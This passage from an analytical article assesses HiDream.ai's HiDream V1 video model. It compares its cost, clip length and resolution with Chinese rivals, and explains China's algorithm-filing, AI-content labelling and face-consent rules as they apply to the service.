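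Failed clips add to the cost. If a model produces a usable clip with probability $q$, the average cost per usable clip is $C/q$. An October article by 光锥智能, *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, cites a brokerage report that puts Seedance 2.0's success rate at up to about 90%, compared with an earlier industry average of about 20%. If Seedance 2.5 also succeeds 90% of the time, each usable clip costs $2.57 at Arena's median. HiDream V1 would match that cost with a 38% success rate. However, 90% is the top of the brokerage's range, and HiDream V1's rate is unknown.

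### Rivals with 30 seconds or 4K

HiDream V1's 20-second maximum was already behind Seedance 2.5's 30 seconds on launch day. Over the next ten weeks, three more Chinese rivals exceeded HiDream V1's length or resolution:

| Model | Release | Longest clip | Highest resolution | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream V1 | 15 September, internal testing | 20 s | 1080p | Median of $0.97 per video on Arena |
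| Kling 4.0 | 28 September, limited testing | 30 s | 4K | Median of $1.54 per video on Arena |
| Vidu Q4 Preview | 8 October | – | 4K | 0.6 yuan per second at 720p, 0.75 at 1080p |
| MAGI-2 | 25 November | 30 s | At least 1080p | 0.5 yuan per second at 1080p |

Kuaishou, which develops Kling, had not announced an API price for Kling 4.0 by mid-October. Kling's prices at the time were about 1.2 yuan a second for 1080p and 3 yuan a second for 4K, according to 光锥智能. 4K therefore cost 2.5 times as much per second but less per pixel, because a 4K frame has four times as many pixels as a 1080p frame.

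Vidu's developer, Shengshu, advertised a much lower starting price of 0.09 yuan a second, but that was a launch discount. The API prices in the table are about seven to eight times as high. ByteDance raised its price for 720p video without reference material by 52%, from 46 yuan per million tokens for Seedance 2.0 to 70 yuan for Seedance 2.5.

MAGI-2 puts the most pressure on HiDream V1. A 30-second clip costs 15 yuan (about $2.14) at the list price, and its developer, Sand.ai, plans to release the weights. 爱范儿 puts the price at about a tenth of Seedance 2.5's. Artificial Analysis's October price for Seedance works out at about 4 yuan a second, which makes MAGI-2's price closer to an eighth.

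How much HiDream V1's limits matter depends on the job. 光锥智能 describes production companies that split scripts into 15-second shots and generate each one repeatedly until they get a usable version. The model's 20-second limit is enough for them. A continuous 30-second shot would require joining two clips, and a face or a room could change at the join. 1080p is adequate for short dramas watched on phones, but 4K is better for cropping or large screens.

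Advertisers may care more about reference material than higher resolution. MAGI-2 accepts up to 10 images, 5 videos and 5 audio clips at once, and the user can assign each a role, such as setting the product's appearance or the camera movement. Vidu Q4 Preview accepts 15 images and 3 audio clips, which can keep a character's voice the same from shot to shot. HiDream.ai has not said how many images or videos HiDream V1 accepts.

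### Registering the service in China

Two sets of Chinese rules determine what HiDream.ai must do before or soon after it opens the model to the public. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services have applied since 10 January 2023 to online services in mainland China that use technology to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Labeling of AI-Generated Content*, 2023).

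Both sets of rules require providers to file their algorithms with the authorities if a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The Interim Measures also require a security assessment. A public generator of realistic video would very probably qualify, since its users could fabricate news footage. In practice, the regulator also registers the generative AI service itself, and the Chinese press calls the two procedures "double filing".

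司库财经 writes in a promotional column that HiDream.ai was among the first Chinese companies with multimodal models to complete double filing, but does not give a filing number or name the models. The company had offered video generation to the public since 2024, so the filings may well cover an older product. They suggest that HiDream.ai knows the procedure, but do not show that it has registered HiDream V1.

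The model may not have needed registration in September. The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Testing among employees fits that exemption, but a test open to many outside users would be harder to classify. Once the service opens, it should be easy to check whether the company has filed, because the deep synthesis provisions require any company that has filed to display its filing number prominently on its website or app.

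### Visible and embedded labels

China's labelling rules are in the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The China Internet Information Office, also known in English as the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them with three other government bodies. They took effect on 1 September 2025 (Caixin, *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse*, 2025), a year before HiDream V1's launch.

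China's rules on AI-generated content require two kinds of label. 国家互联网信息办公室's *9 月起施行！网信办发布 AI 生成合成内容标识办法* defines a visible label as text, sound or graphics that users can clearly perceive, and an embedded label as information in the file's data that users don't easily notice. For video, the visible label must appear in the opening picture and near the player, and providers may repeat it in the middle or at the end.

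China's mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025 specifies how AI-generated content must be labeled, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates it into English. A video's text label must indicate both that AI was involved and that the content is generated or synthetic, so "AI生成" ("AI-generated") would be enough. The height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side, and the label must stay on screen for at least two seconds at normal speed.

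In a 1080p clip from HiDream V1, at 30 frames a second, the label's characters must be at least 54 pixels high and stay on screen for 60 frames, or two seconds. The label would cover 40% of a 5-second clip but 10% of a 20-second one. An editor who joined ten short clips into an advertisement would have ten labels to deal with.

Article 9 of the rules lets a provider supply a video without the visible label if the user asks for one and the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The provider must record who received the file and keep that record for at least six months. This exception does not cover the embedded label.

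The embedded label goes in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture and sound. It must record that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and an identifying number for the content. The standard puts these in an "AIGC" field, which also has space for the platform that distributes the video and that platform's reference number. A separate technical guide explains how to write the field into video files. The standards committee TC260 adopted the guide on 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content*.

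Metadata is easy to lose because a screen recording is a new file without the original's metadata, and many editing programs discard fields they do not recognize. A digital watermark, a hidden pattern in the picture or sound, is harder to remove, but the rules encourage watermarks and do not require them. The rules do require social media platforms to check uploaded files for the embedded label. If the label is missing but the platform detects other signs of generation, it must mark the video as suspected AI content.

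HiDream.ai's launch release does not mention registration or either kind of label. Companies rarely cover these matters in launch announcements, so the omission is not evidence of a violation. They normally appear in the user agreement, which must, under Article 8, explain the labels, and in the filing application, which must, under Article 12, include material about labelling. A downloaded clip would be better evidence than either document, because anyone could check its opening frames and metadata.

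### Real people's faces and voices

A model that animates photographs and generates matching speech can make a real person appear to say something they never said. Under Article 14 of China's deep synthesis provisions, a service that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt them to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. Animating someone's photograph so that they speak new words would probably count as editing a face.

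A consent prompt is a weak safeguard by itself, because a user can tick the box without asking anyone. A provider can do more by refusing photographs of well-known people, requiring a live recording from the person whose face the user uploads, or responding quickly to complaints. HiDream.ai's release does not describe a consent prompt or any of these other measures.

Whether the service requires consent to depict real people matters for this model because 智东西 connects its training with *EvoID*'s method for reproducing a particular person's face. 智东西 based its basketball trial on an NBA game but does not say whether the generated players resembled real ones, or whether the model would have refused to generate them if so. Testers could use photographs of people who had agreed to take part, and check whether the service asks about consent and what it does when the user says there is none.
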